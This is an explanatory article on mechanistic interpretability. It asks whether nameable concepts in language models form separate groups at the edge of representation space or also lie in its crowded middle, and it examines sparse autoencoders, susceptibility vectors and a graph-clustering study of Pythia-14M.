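# Do interpretable concepts in language models sit at the edge or in the crowded middle of representation space?

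## What "edge" and "middle" mean in a model's representations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, examine the numbers a neural network computes internally to learn how it produces its output. Much of their current work is on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. One aim is to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can name, such as "this text is in French" or "this bracket opens a function call". They look for these parts either as groups of inputs to which the model responds similarly or as directions in the model's internal vectors that track one property of the text.

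*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) grouped words in context by how a small model's components respond when each word gets more weight in the data. It found nameable groups at the boundary of the data, using a procedure that sets aside the crowded main body. Methods that rebuild a model's internal vectors from a stock of learned directions never rebuild them exactly, so they also leave a remainder. We don't yet know whether the crowded middle or the remainder contains anything people could understand, and the answer affects how much of a model anyone can claim to understand.

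### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (punctuation marks and line breaks count as well). For each token the model keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and every layer of the model adds to it. In GPT-2, an early open model that still serves as a test bed, the list has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. These numbers are the model's activations, and the running vector is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the update at layer $\ell$, with normalisation steps left out, as

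$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is a small network that transforms the information at one position. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier components have added. Stopping GPT-2 at its middle layer gives one point in a 768-dimensional space for each token. The points from a few million tokens form a cloud with an edge and a middle.

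"Representation space" here means any space in which each token in its context is one point. The coordinates can be activations or other measurements. For example, the susceptibility vectors of Gordon and colleagues have one number per attention head, which measures that head's response to the token. These vectors form a different cloud of points from the activations, so a token at the edge of one cloud may lie in the middle of the other.

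### Features and superposition

The survey defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across different contexts. It need not have a name in any human language. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and most researchers assume that the model represents it as a direction in its activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation as the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_1, W_2, \dots$ are the features' directions and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are their strengths. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear, so the features themselves can be complicated functions of the text.

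A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. A model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like a faint trace of several others, an effect called interference.

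Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate why sparsity matters with three colours in a plane. Let red point along $(1, 0)$, green along $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue along $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A dark red, with red at one third and green and blue at zero, lands on $(\tfrac13, 0)$. A salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue at two thirds each, lands on the same point. If a colour may use at most two of the three, each point represents only one colour, but salmon is excluded.

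### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

If a model stores its features in superposition, single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the feature directions have to come from somewhere else. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write its encoder and decoder as

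$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is a latent, and each latent has a direction of its own, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

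$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + S(z),$$

where $S$ penalises active latents. In the common TopK design $S$ is zero, because the function $\sigma$ itself keeps the $k$ largest entries and deletes the others. The average number of active latents per token is called $L_0$. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, trained SAEs on GPT-2 with 3,072 latents, of which at most 64 could be active on any one token.

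The standard score is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time.

What the SAE fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, is its error vector, one of the things researchers call "dark matter". To reason about its contents, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part:

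$$x = \sum_i w_i\,y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x).$$

The $y_i$ are feature directions and the $w_i$ are their strengths. The dense part is whatever does not fit the sparse scheme, whether random noise or some other kind of structure. The error vector then has three sources: features the dictionary never learned, the dense part, and inaccuracies introduced by the SAE itself. The size of each source, and how much of the error a linear map can predict, must be measured.

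### Four things that "the bulk" can mean

People discussing what interpretability misses often refer to "the bulk" of a model's activity. The term covers four distinctions, which do not all apply to the same kind of object.

In a cloud of tokens, the bulk is the crowded central part, as opposed to the groups that stand apart from it. This is the sense of "bulk" that matters for clustering, which sorts tokens.

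When "edge" and "middle" refer to frequency, they describe how often a latent fires. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies dense latents, which it defines as those that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some of these track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Such a latent has no location in the cloud, because it fires on tokens both at the edge and in the middle.

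"Edge" and "middle" can describe directions, classified by how much the representations vary along them. The first principal component is the direction along which they vary most, and in many models it accounts for most of the total variance. Thousands of other directions share the rest.

When applied to reconstruction, "edge" and "middle" distinguish the explained part of a single vector, $\hat{x}$, from the error. Every token's vector has both parts, wherever it lies in the space.

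One concept can be central in one of these senses and peripheral in another. An example in GPT-2 is the property of being the first token in a text. This property is rare by frequency. Delisle and Tan measured 9,811 tokens from at most 128 passages, so at most about 1.3% were first tokens. It is also peripheral in the cloud, because first tokens set off massive activations, which are single values that exceed ordinary ones by factors of a thousand to a million according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). This happens almost regardless of which token comes first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the effect to the fact that a first token can attend only to itself, so the attention module treats it the same way in every text. By variance, however, the property is the most central in the model, because first tokens supply nearly all of the variance.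 The first principal component held 96.66% of the variance across all the tokens, but only 3.89% when Delisle and Tan left out the first position and fitted the component again.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger open model, by contrast, the same exclusion only lowers the figure from 99.87% to 99.68%, so other tokens must also carry the dominant direction. Periods and line breaks are likely candidates, since *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that they follow a similar path to first tokens.

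Confusing variance with content also distorts the FVU. If the first component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the score splits into

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}},$$

where "content" means everything outside that component. SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so a $w_1$ close to 1 drives the total towards zero whatever happens elsewhere. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan obtained SAEs that explain 99.96% of the variance and still miss 33.0% of the content. Not every published score has this flaw. For several widely used collections of SAEs, among them Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the median ratio between the two scores is only 1.02 to 1.05. But a statement that some dictionary "explains 99% of the activations" means little until one knows which directions the 99% came from.

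### Strong features, weak features and the crowd

A toy case shows that we can't assume groups at the edge of the cloud mean structure and a featureless crowd means none.

Suppose that tokens scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 along any direction. A token that carries a single feature of strength 10 lies ten standard deviations out, and any method that looks for separate groups will find it, along with other tokens that carry the same feature as strongly. Another token carries ten features of strength 1, along ten directions at right angles. It is one standard deviation from the centre along each of them, and about a third of all tokens lie at least that far out. Its feature strengths also add up to 10, but its total displacement is only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and it does not stand apart from the other tokens.

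The scatter, which this version treats as noise, may just as well consist of features. For example, suppose a space of 1,000 dimensions holds 10,000 features with randomly chosen directions, and every token carries ten of them at strength 1. Two tokens that share no feature then lie about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ apart. If some tokens also carry one further feature, the same for all of them, at strength 10, they are still about 4.5 from each other but about 11 from all other tokens, so they form a tight group at the edge. Two ordinary tokens, without that strong feature, lie about $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ apart if they have one feature in common, which is barely closer than two that share none. Each ordinary token also has near neighbours through all ten of its features, so the tokens that share any one of these features never form a separate group.

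The ten features are still easy to read. Projecting a token onto a feature's direction gives about 1 if the feature is present and about 0 if it is absent, with interference of only about 0.1 from the others. The weak features are harder to read on the isolated tokens, where the strong feature raises the interference to about 0.3 unless that feature is subtracted first.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove general results of this kind. For $n$ suitably spread directions in $d$ dimensions, a simple readout (project, subtract a threshold, discard negative values) identifies exactly which features are active, with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features is at most of the order of $d/\log n$. In a space the size of a language model's, that allows a great many features to be active at once. The theorem assumes that every feature is either absent or present at strength 1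 and that the directions are already known, which limits what it implies for real models. An SAE has to learn the directions from data, so the theorem shows that a crowded token can hold recoverable information, but not that any current tool will recover it.

Sometimes the features behind a point in the middle can't be recovered. In the colour example, red, green and blue at full strength cancel exactly, so white and black both land on the origin. A token at the origin of such a space might have no active features or three strong ones, and you couldn't tell which from the vector alone.

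The same reasoning applies outside activation space. Gordon and colleagues derive each susceptibility vector as a weighted sum of responses to many patterns in the data, and expect groups to form where tokens share one dominant pattern. If they are right, a token in the main body, outside these groups, may have no pattern the model responds to, or several of comparable weight, so a crowded middle does not by itself show that structure is absent.

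### Three views, and what would tell them apart

The edge view is that the groups and directions current tools can name are the model's interpretable units, and the rest is noise or a mixture that cannot be named. The rare-concept view is that the middle and the remainder consist of many ordinary features, each too rare or too weak for current dictionaries to have learned. The other-units view is that the middle and the remainder contain real structure that does not come as single sparse directions or separate groups, so a bigger dictionary of the same kind would still miss it.

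At least one clear example supports the other-units view. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and does not break down into two independent features. All three views could also be partly true, each describing a different portion of the same activation, in which case the dispute is about how large each portion is.

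One way to test these views is to train ever larger SAEs at a fixed $L_0$. The rare-concept view predicts that the error will keep shrinking and that the new latents will stand for progressively rarer things, while the edge view and the other-units view both predict that the error will level off. To separate those two, researchers have to fit units of another shape, such as planes, circles or directions that are always active, and check whether they account for the remaining error and whether changing them alters the model's output in the expected way.

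A second test is to run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Any drop in accuracy is evidence against the idea that the remainder is just noise. It does not fully refute the edge view, because part of the activation can be necessary for prediction without representing anything a person could name. This is probably the hardest point on which to persuade someone who holds that view, and only successfully naming what the remainder represents would do it.

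One can also test this directly by picking a concept whose direction is already known and comparing how well a linear readout detects it on tokens in the middle and at the edge. Equal accuracy would mean that a token's position in the cloud reflects how much one feature dominates it, as in the toy case, and is a poor measure of how much information the token carries. Poor accuracy in the middle would be harder to interpret, because interference, a badly estimated direction or the absence of the concept could each cause it.

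## The case that interpretable units are groups at the edge

The best evidence for the edge view comes from Gordon and colleagues' study of Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They sorted tokens into 510 groups without a list of concepts to look for, and could label nearly all of them. The groups come from susceptibility vectors, not from activations or an SAE.

### Susceptibilities

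Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced this measurement in *Structural Inference* (2025), borrowing the idea from physics. A physicist can learn about a material by applying a weak magnetic field and recording how strongly the material responds. For a language model, a small change in the data takes the place of the field.

If a small extra share $\epsilon$ of the training data consisted of a single context $x$ followed by a token $y$, training would favour slightly different weights, and the behaviour of the model's components would shift a little. The susceptibility of a component $C$, such as an attention head, to this pair is the rate at which its expected behaviour shifts as $\epsilon$ grows from zero.

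Nobody has to retrain the model to find this rate. The loss on a token, $\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w)$, is high when a model with weights $w$ gives the token a low probability, and $L(w)$ is the average loss over all the data. Baker and colleagues treat the weights near the trained ones as a range of possibilities. Each setting $w$ has a probability proportional to $\exp(-n\beta L(w))$, multiplied by a factor that penalises distance from the trained weights. Here $n$ is the amount of data and $\beta$ controls how strongly a high loss counts against a setting. Adding the extra share of one pair changes the average loss by $\epsilon(\ell_{xy} - L)$. The expected value of any quantity $\phi_C$ then changes at a rate of $-n\beta$ times its covariance with $\ell_{xy} - L$. Dividing by $n\beta$ leaves the definition:

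$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

The quantity $\phi_C(w)$ is the change in average loss when only the weights of $C$ move away from their trained values. Gordon and colleagues estimate the covariance by taking noisy training steps around the trained weights and recording 100 weight settings in each of four runs. The formula relates a change in the data to a change in the model, so one can also use it in reverse. *Patterning* (2026) describes how to choose training data this way that would produce a wanted structure.

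If the susceptibility is negative, changes to $C$ that worsen the model's predictions in general also tend to make $y$ less probable after $x$. The component presumably helps to predict $y$, which Baker and colleagues call expression. If the susceptibility is positive, those changes tend to make $y$ *more* probable, so the component normally lowers the probability of $y$, which they call suppression. In a 3-million-parameter model, some heads suppressed the continuation of phrases that had already occurred in the text, such as "Prior Art".

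Repeating the calculation for every component gives the token's susceptibility vector, which has 32 entries for Pythia-14M. Two tokens have similar vectors when the same components help or hinder their prediction. The vectors seem to record more than how hard each token is to predict. In the 3-million-parameter model, Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities had very little correlation with the loss on a token, or with the change in that loss when they disabled a head. They also found that the same token could have a positive susceptibility in one context and a negative one in another.

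### The data and the standardisation

Gordon and colleagues sampled 780,000 token-context pairs, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The parts include program code, court opinions, medical papers, patents, Wikipedia and general web text. Equal sampling gives emails from the energy company Enron as much weight as the web text, and one pair in thirteen comes from computer-generated mathematics exercises. Such repetitive sources are likely to produce clear groups.

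Before looking for groups, they rescale each component's susceptibilities to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that components with large values don't dominate. They then subtract from each token's vector the average of its entries. This removes what all components have in common, which they treat as equivalent to removing the first principal component. In Pythia-14M, that principal component accounts for 71% of the variance, so the search for groups uses roughly the remaining 29%.

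Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found in *Embryology of a Language Model* that the discarded direction in the 3-million-parameter model orders tokens by whether the heads, taken together, express or suppress them. Removing it makes sense for finding finer distinctions, because it would otherwise dominate every distance. But "edge" and "middle" in this work describe the cloud after one readable direction has been removed.

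### How the algorithm finds a group

The standardised vectors become a graph in which each pair is a node with links to its 45 nearest neighbours. The link between two vectors $u$ and $v$ has the weight

$$w(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v}\right),$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the distance from $u$ to its 45th neighbour. This "self-tuning" weight measures distance relative to the local spacing. Two points whose separation equals both of their $\sigma$ values have a link of weight $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, whether they lie in a crowded region or a sparse one.

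A good group has strong links inside it and weak links to everything else. Conductance measures this for any set $S$ of nodes:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\big(\mathrm{vol}(S),\,\mathrm{vol}(\bar S)\big)}.$$

The numerator is the total weight of the links from $S$ to the rest of the graph, $\bar S$. The volume of a set, vol, is the sum of the link weights at its nodes. If the link weights at a group's nodes add up to 1,000, and the links leading outside have a total weight of 100, the group's conductance is 0.1. A set of nodes chosen at random has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all its links lead elsewhere.

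There are too many possible sets to check, so the algorithm searches around one node at a time. Each search uses a random walk that starts at a randomly chosen node, the seed, and is more likely to follow heavier links. At each step the walk has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jumping back to the seed. The share of time it spends at a node is that node's personalised PageRank, a local version of the measure Google used to rank web pages. The algorithm sorts the nodes by this share, computes the conductance of the top two, the top three and so on, and keeps the set with the lowest value. Andersen, Chung and Lang (2007) proved in *Using PageRank to Locally Partition a Graph* that such an ordering reveals a low-conductance set when the graph contains one and the walk starts from a suitable place. With the settings used for Pythia-14M, one search reaches about 10,000 nodes.

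Each search ends in one of three ways:

- If the best set contains more than 99% of the nodes that the search reached, the algorithm concludes that the seed lies in the main body. It reports no group and strikes every node it reached off the list of possible seeds.
- If the best set has fewer than 20 nodes, the algorithm treats the seed as an isolated point and strikes off only that seed.
- Otherwise it accepts the set as a cluster and strikes off its members.

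The algorithm then draws another seed from the list, and it stops when less than 0.1% of the nodes remain.

A grid shows why a seed in the middle leads to rejection. If every point has four neighbours and every link has a weight of 1, a square block of $m \times m$ points has a volume of $4m^2$ and $4m$ links leading out of it, so its conductance is $1/m$. A block of 10 by 10 points has a conductance of 0.1, and a block of 100 by 100, which has about as many nodes as one search reaches, has a conductance of 0.01. Larger blocks always score better, so the best set includes almost everything within reach and the algorithm rejects it.

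Now suppose the seed sits in a block of 30 by 30 points with only 12 links to the rest of the grid. The block's conductance is about 0.003, lower than the larger area's 0.01, so the search stops at the block's boundary and the algorithm accepts the block.

Most early random seeds also land in the main body because it is so large. Each rejection there removes about 10,000 possible seeds, while an accepted cluster has 976 members on average. The main body therefore soon disappears from the list of possible seeds, and later seeds come from the groups around it.

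In their main text, Gordon and colleagues attribute the early rejections to high conductance, but the algorithm in their appendix has no conductance cutoff. It rejects a set only when the set extends as far as the search did. A rejection therefore means that the search found no boundary around the seed, whether or not the tokens in the set have something in common.

### The 510 groups

A cluster of identical tokens would be a modest discovery, since anyone can sort text by its words. Gordon and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the grouping follows what a token does in its context. The same token often falls into different clusters according to its use:

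| Token | Use in one cluster | Use in another cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication sign | Marker for italic text |
| Opening parenthesis | Before the argument of a function, as in f(x) | Before a multiple-choice option, as in (a) |
| Dollar sign | Start of a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language | End of a formula |
| Full stop | Decimal point | End of a statement in a mathematics exercise |
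| 00 | Minutes in a time of day | Part of a hexadecimal number in code |

Double quotation marks also separate into opening and closing ones, and most of the quotation marks in program code form a further cluster elsewhere.

Conversely, different tokens can share a cluster because they do the same job. One cluster contains the letters h, u, y, o and w where they serve as variable names after a multiplication sign. Another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and a third contains "thus", "therefore" and "hence". But a typical cluster has little variety. The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster is 1.23, which corresponds to between two and four equally common tokens, depending on whether entropy is measured in bits or nats.

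Some clusters form sequences that follow the structure of a document. In HTML, there are clusters for a tag's opening angle bracket, name, attributes and final bracket, and for the parts of the matching closing tag. Similar sequences cover code blocks, multiple-choice questions and mathematics exercises. The exercises start with "Let" or "Suppose", define the variables, then move to "Calculate" and the answer.

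Most of the 510 groups concern grammar, code, mathematics or formatting, and others are fixed phrases such as "United States" and "based on". A few are based more on meaning, such as one for months and seasons and another for "people" and similar plural nouns. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that even their most abstract examples are rather low-level. A model this small may have few richer concepts to find, so we can't tell from this result whether abstract concepts would also form separate groups.

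The evidence that the groups have a consistent theme is good but narrow. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the labels, and the authors reviewed them. They describe a further check of 30 random clusters, but the appendix shows 30 random samples from each of 12 clusters, only some of which they had chosen at random. In seven of the 12, including all the randomly chosen ones, more than 90% of the samples fit the theme, excluding unclear cases. The cluster for "be" in phrases such as "to be" scored 29 out of 30. The worst result was 15 out of 27, for a cluster of capital letters in names that the authors had picked because its tokens were unusually varied.

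Some of the themes are also rather broad. For one cluster, a sample counted as correct if it was either the contents of a closing HTML tag or part of a citation. Both often involve the letter "b" after a symbol, so the group may be real, but its label combines two functions that a person would keep separate.

Two further results make it unlikely that the clusters are accidents of this one calculation. The same clusters stay well separated when the graph is built from the susceptibilities of larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Replacing the loss-guided weight settings with random noise around the trained weights produced only 288 clusters.

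### Do sparse autoencoders find the same units?

If the clusters reflect real parts of the model's organisation, a different method should find some of them too. Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with SAE latents. No trained SAEs existed for Pythia-14M, so they used SAEs from three layers of Pythia-70M, a larger model of the same family. Each SAE had 32,768 latents.

To compare a latent with a cluster, they took up to 30 of the cluster's token-context pairs and cut a window of about 60 tokens around each target token. They counted the latent as active on the target if its value there was at least 0.1 and reached the 90th percentile of its values across the window. A latent matched the cluster if it was active on the target in at least 80% of the samples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) have a match.

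A latent that fires everywhere could also pass this test, so the authors measured how often each matching latent was active on samples from 20 other clusters. Almost all were active on less than 5% of those samples. For example, the latent that matches "True" and "False" as answers to mathematics exercises was active on 90% of the samples from its own cluster and 0.2% of the others.

The authors warn against reading too much into the 50.8% rate. Several latents usually fire on one token, but their method assigns each token to only one cluster. A token that fits two patterns may activate latents for both but join the cluster for only one. An unmatched cluster may therefore still be real, and even a matched cluster may not correspond exactly to its latent.

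Their complete list of matches gives another reason for caution, because different clusters can share a latent. One latent matches four separate clusters of the word "and", which may only mean that the SAE draws coarser distinctions than the clustering does. But another matches the double space between multiple-choice options, the word "lot" in "a lot" and the word "type" in a piece of markup. Perhaps it responds to something these tokens share, such as being very easy to predict. It can hardly represent all three concepts in the cluster labels, so counting all 259 matches equally overstates the support.

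The comparison is also incomplete as support for the edge view, because it tests whether each cluster has a matching latent but not whether each latent has a matching cluster. The three SAEs have 98,304 latents in total, and at most 259 appear as matches. Many of the others may be inactive, redundant or impossible to interpret. But if a good number can be interpreted, their tokens either lie in the main body of the susceptibility cloud or are scattered across several clusters. Gordon and colleagues did not check where those tokens lie.

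### Why nameable patterns should form groups

Gordon and colleagues offer a reason why understandable patterns should stand apart from the crowd, which makes the edge view more convincing. They start from the text itself, writing the probability of each next token as a large table $q(y \mid x)$ with a column for every context and a row for every possible continuation. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks the table into a sum of simpler patterns called modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of contexts with the pattern of continuations that tends to follow them.

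For a particular token in its context, the propensity $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ is the weight of $x$ on context pattern $\alpha$ times the weight of $y$ on continuation pattern $\beta$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ belong to the same mode, a large value means that this mode is a major reason for $y$ to follow $x$. Propensities depend only on the text. The model enters through its response $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ to each combination of patterns, and together they give the susceptibility vector:

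$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

The last term is a constant that makes the average zero. If many tokens follow their contexts for the same dominant reason $\alpha$, and the model responds strongly to it, the same large term appears in all their vectors. This term pushes the vectors in the same direction, away from the rest, so they form a group. If the model has not learned to respond to $\alpha$, the term is close to zero and no group forms.

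This would explain why the groups can be named, since a short label can express a dominant shared reason. It remains a hypothesis for real text because computing the modes would require the full table of probabilities, which nobody has. Gordon and colleagues instead infer the dominant modes from the clusters, so they cannot check the clusters against independently known modes.

They illustrate modes with three contexts that all end in a full stop. After the context $x_C$ the next token is always a capitalised word, $y_C$. After $x_N$ it is always a line break, $y_N$. The third context, $x_E$, allows either, with probability $a$ for the capitalised word and $b = 1 - a$ for the line break. If the three contexts are equally common, the table is

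$$
\begin{array}{c|ccc}
 & x_C & x_N & x_E \\ \hline
y_C & 1 & 0 & a \\
y_N & 0 & 1 & b
\end{array}
$$

For $a = b = \tfrac12$ there are two modes. The first has the continuation pattern $y_C + y_N$ and the context pattern $x_C + x_N + x_E$, and it represents what all three contexts share, which is that one of these two tokens comes next. The second has the patterns $y_C - y_N$ and $x_C - x_N$, and it distinguishes contexts that require a capitalised word from contexts that require a line break. The ambiguous context has zero weight on the second mode because its column in the table is exactly the average of the other two.

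Gordon and colleagues show that the weight is zero for every value of $a$, even if a capitalised word follows $x_E$ nine times out of ten. That depends on there being only one ambiguous context. The two clear contexts alone would leave the choice of modes open, and $x_E$ settles it by aligning the first mode with its own mixture of continuations. With a second ambiguous context, the exact zero disappears. Suppose that one of them leads to a capitalised word 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and that all four contexts are equally common. Their weights on the second mode are then in the following proportions:

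| Context | Chance of a capitalised word | Relative weight on the second mode |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, capitalised word | 100% | 0.56 |
| Ambiguous | 90% | 0.42 |
| Ambiguous | 20% | −0.55 |
| Clear, line break | 0% | −0.83 |

The ambiguous contexts now have some weight, but they still lie between the clear ones. This is true in general. A context's weight on a mode is an average over its possible continuations, so a context with mixed continuations can never be more extreme than the clear contexts whose continuations it mixes.

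This suggests that tokens with several competing reasons should collect in the middle of the susceptibility cloud. No single term dominates their vectors, and few other tokens have the same mixture, so they would not form a group of their own. Gordon and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and their mathematics does not guarantee it. The overall length of a token's list of propensities depends only on how rare its context is, so a token with mixed reasons and a token with one clear reason have equally long lists if their contexts are equally common. The mixed token ends up near the centre only if the model responds weakly to most of the modes involved or if the responses partly cancel. Both seem plausible for a small model with 32 components, but nobody has measured them.

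If the inference is right, the theory fits the edge view less well than the clusters do, because each of the competing patterns might have a good name.

### What Gordon and colleagues claim

Gordon and colleagues claim that Pythia-14M has developed specialised responses to hundreds of patterns in its data, and that clusters reveal these patterns. They do not argue that only the edge is interpretable. They designed the repeated searches to get past the main body because, they say, a single search tends to find it "rather than the peripheral structures we seek". They did not try to label samples from the main body, so we cannot compare the labelled clusters with the middle. A random token there and its 45 nearest neighbours may often share an obvious theme too.

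Their own results give some evidence that the method misses patterns people can name. Their map of the cloud marks 12 example groups, and one of them, the full stop at the end of an ordinary sentence, matches none of the 510 clusters. They also found fewer clusters in larger models, between 241 and 358. One explanation they offer is that larger models respond to more modes, which may blur the groups together. They suggest that dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs, may be necessary to recover more of the structure from susceptibility vectors, so they presumably think the blurred part contains some.

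Earlier work by several of the same researchers describes order inside the main body. Wang and colleagues drew the susceptibility cloud of the 3-million-parameter model with UMAP, a technique that flattens a high-dimensional cloud into a picture while keeping neighbours together where possible. The result is a long, thin body with bands of different kinds of token. Word endings lie along one side, numbers form a streak near the middle, and word beginnings lie towards one end. Only the tokens for spaces and line breaks stick out, as a separate "fin". The bands show that a token's position within the body carries information, but they are much coarser than the 510 clusters. Most of the categories, such as "contains a digit", describe the token itself and reveal little about what the model does with it.

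A pattern can also lie inside the body in one model and at its boundary in another. According to *Interesting examples*, an unsigned web page about such maps, words that begin a sentence, such as "The" and "These", form a clear streak in the small model but spread along the boundary in the larger Pythia models. Multiplication signs become more diffuse in models above 70 million parameters. These observations come from UMAP pictures, which can distort distances and densities, so they need to be checked against the underlying vectors. But the group of words that begin a sentence is equally easy to name in all these models, wherever it lies on the map.

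## Whether the clustering method itself puts the groups at the edge

Gordon and colleagues show that many nameable patterns form separate groups of tokens. Their algorithm can return only such groups, so the result doesn't show that nameable patterns exist only there. The algorithm will miss a concept whose tokens are scattered through the main body of the cloud, however clearly the model represents that concept. How serious this limitation is depends on how well separated a group must be before the algorithm reports it, and on how thoroughly it searches the crowded part of the cloud.

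### Separation is not position

The algorithm does not measure how far a point lies from the centre of the cloud. Conductance only compares the links that leave a set with all the links its members have, so a tight group of points in the middle, with a gap around it, would also count as a cluster. The clusters seem to lie at the boundary because of the order of the search, in which the main body tends to go first, and because of the UMAP picture of the cloud.

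Gordon and colleagues call UMAP "purely illustrative" and base no claim on it alone. They warn that setting the number of neighbours too low can create misleading clusters. Their UMAP plot still includes the direction that all components share, which accounts for 71% of the variance, but they remove this direction before clustering. A group at the edge of the plot therefore need not be at the edge of the data they clustered. They could check this by comparing how far cluster members and main-body points are from the mean in the standardised vectors, but they do not report this comparison.

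### A real group inside a featureless grid

In the square grid from the previous section, a featureless region of 10,000 points, about as many as one search reaches, has a conductance of 0.01.

The algorithm can miss a real group in this grid. An ordinary block of 10 by 10 points has 400 link ends, of which 40 lead out, so it scores 0.1. If the members of one such block are more closely related to each other than to their neighbours, and half of those 40 link ends meet inside the block instead, it scores 0.05. A search that starts inside the block still doesn't return it, because the algorithm keeps the lowest score and the whole featureless region scores 0.01. The algorithm would return the block only if no more than three of the original 40 links still led out.

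This result depends on the effective dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent directions in which the points spread out locally. In a grid of $d$ dimensions, a block of $k$ points has a conductance of about

$$\mathrm{Cond}(k) \approx k^{-1/d},$$

because its surface grows more slowly than its volume. Leskovec, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *Community Structure in Large Networks*, confirmed this relation for a chain, a flat grid and a cube. As the dimension rises, large regions lose their advantage:

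| Effective dimension | Featureless region of 10,000 points | Ordinary block of 100 points | Group with 5% of its connections leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | Passed over |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.22 | Narrowly passed over |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.40 | Found |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.63 | Found |

The susceptibility graph differs from a grid in that each point has at least 45 neighbours. This raises the conductance of featureless regions and makes a real group somewhat easier to find, but the trend with dimension should be the same. If the cloud is locally close to two-dimensional, the algorithm misses groups that are well separated by any ordinary standard. If it has ten effective dimensions, the algorithm may instead accept poorly separated groups, because a featureless region then has such high conductance that a set with more than a third of its connections leading out can score better. The algorithm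 has no conductance limit that would reject such a set.

Gordon and colleagues don't estimate the effective dimension of the vectors. Each vector has 32 entries, and subtracting each token's average leaves at most 31 independent directions, but the entries are correlated, so the effective dimension could be much lower. The slope of best conductance against group size, plotted on logarithmic axes, would give an estimate. For the western United States power grid, Leskovec and colleagues measured a slope of −0.45, which corresponds to about 2.2 dimensions, close to the true value of 2.

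### How the search treats the crowd

The algorithm may never start a search inside a real group, even if that search would find the group. Suppose a group of 100 points lies deep in the main body. A search that starts nearby will usually visit its members too, and if that search ends in rejection, the algorithm removes them all from the list of possible seeds. A search will start inside the group only if the first seed chosen from the surrounding 10,000 points is one of the group's 100 members, which has a chance of about 1%. Searches from the main body are less likely to reach a group at the edge, so its members stay on the list for longer.

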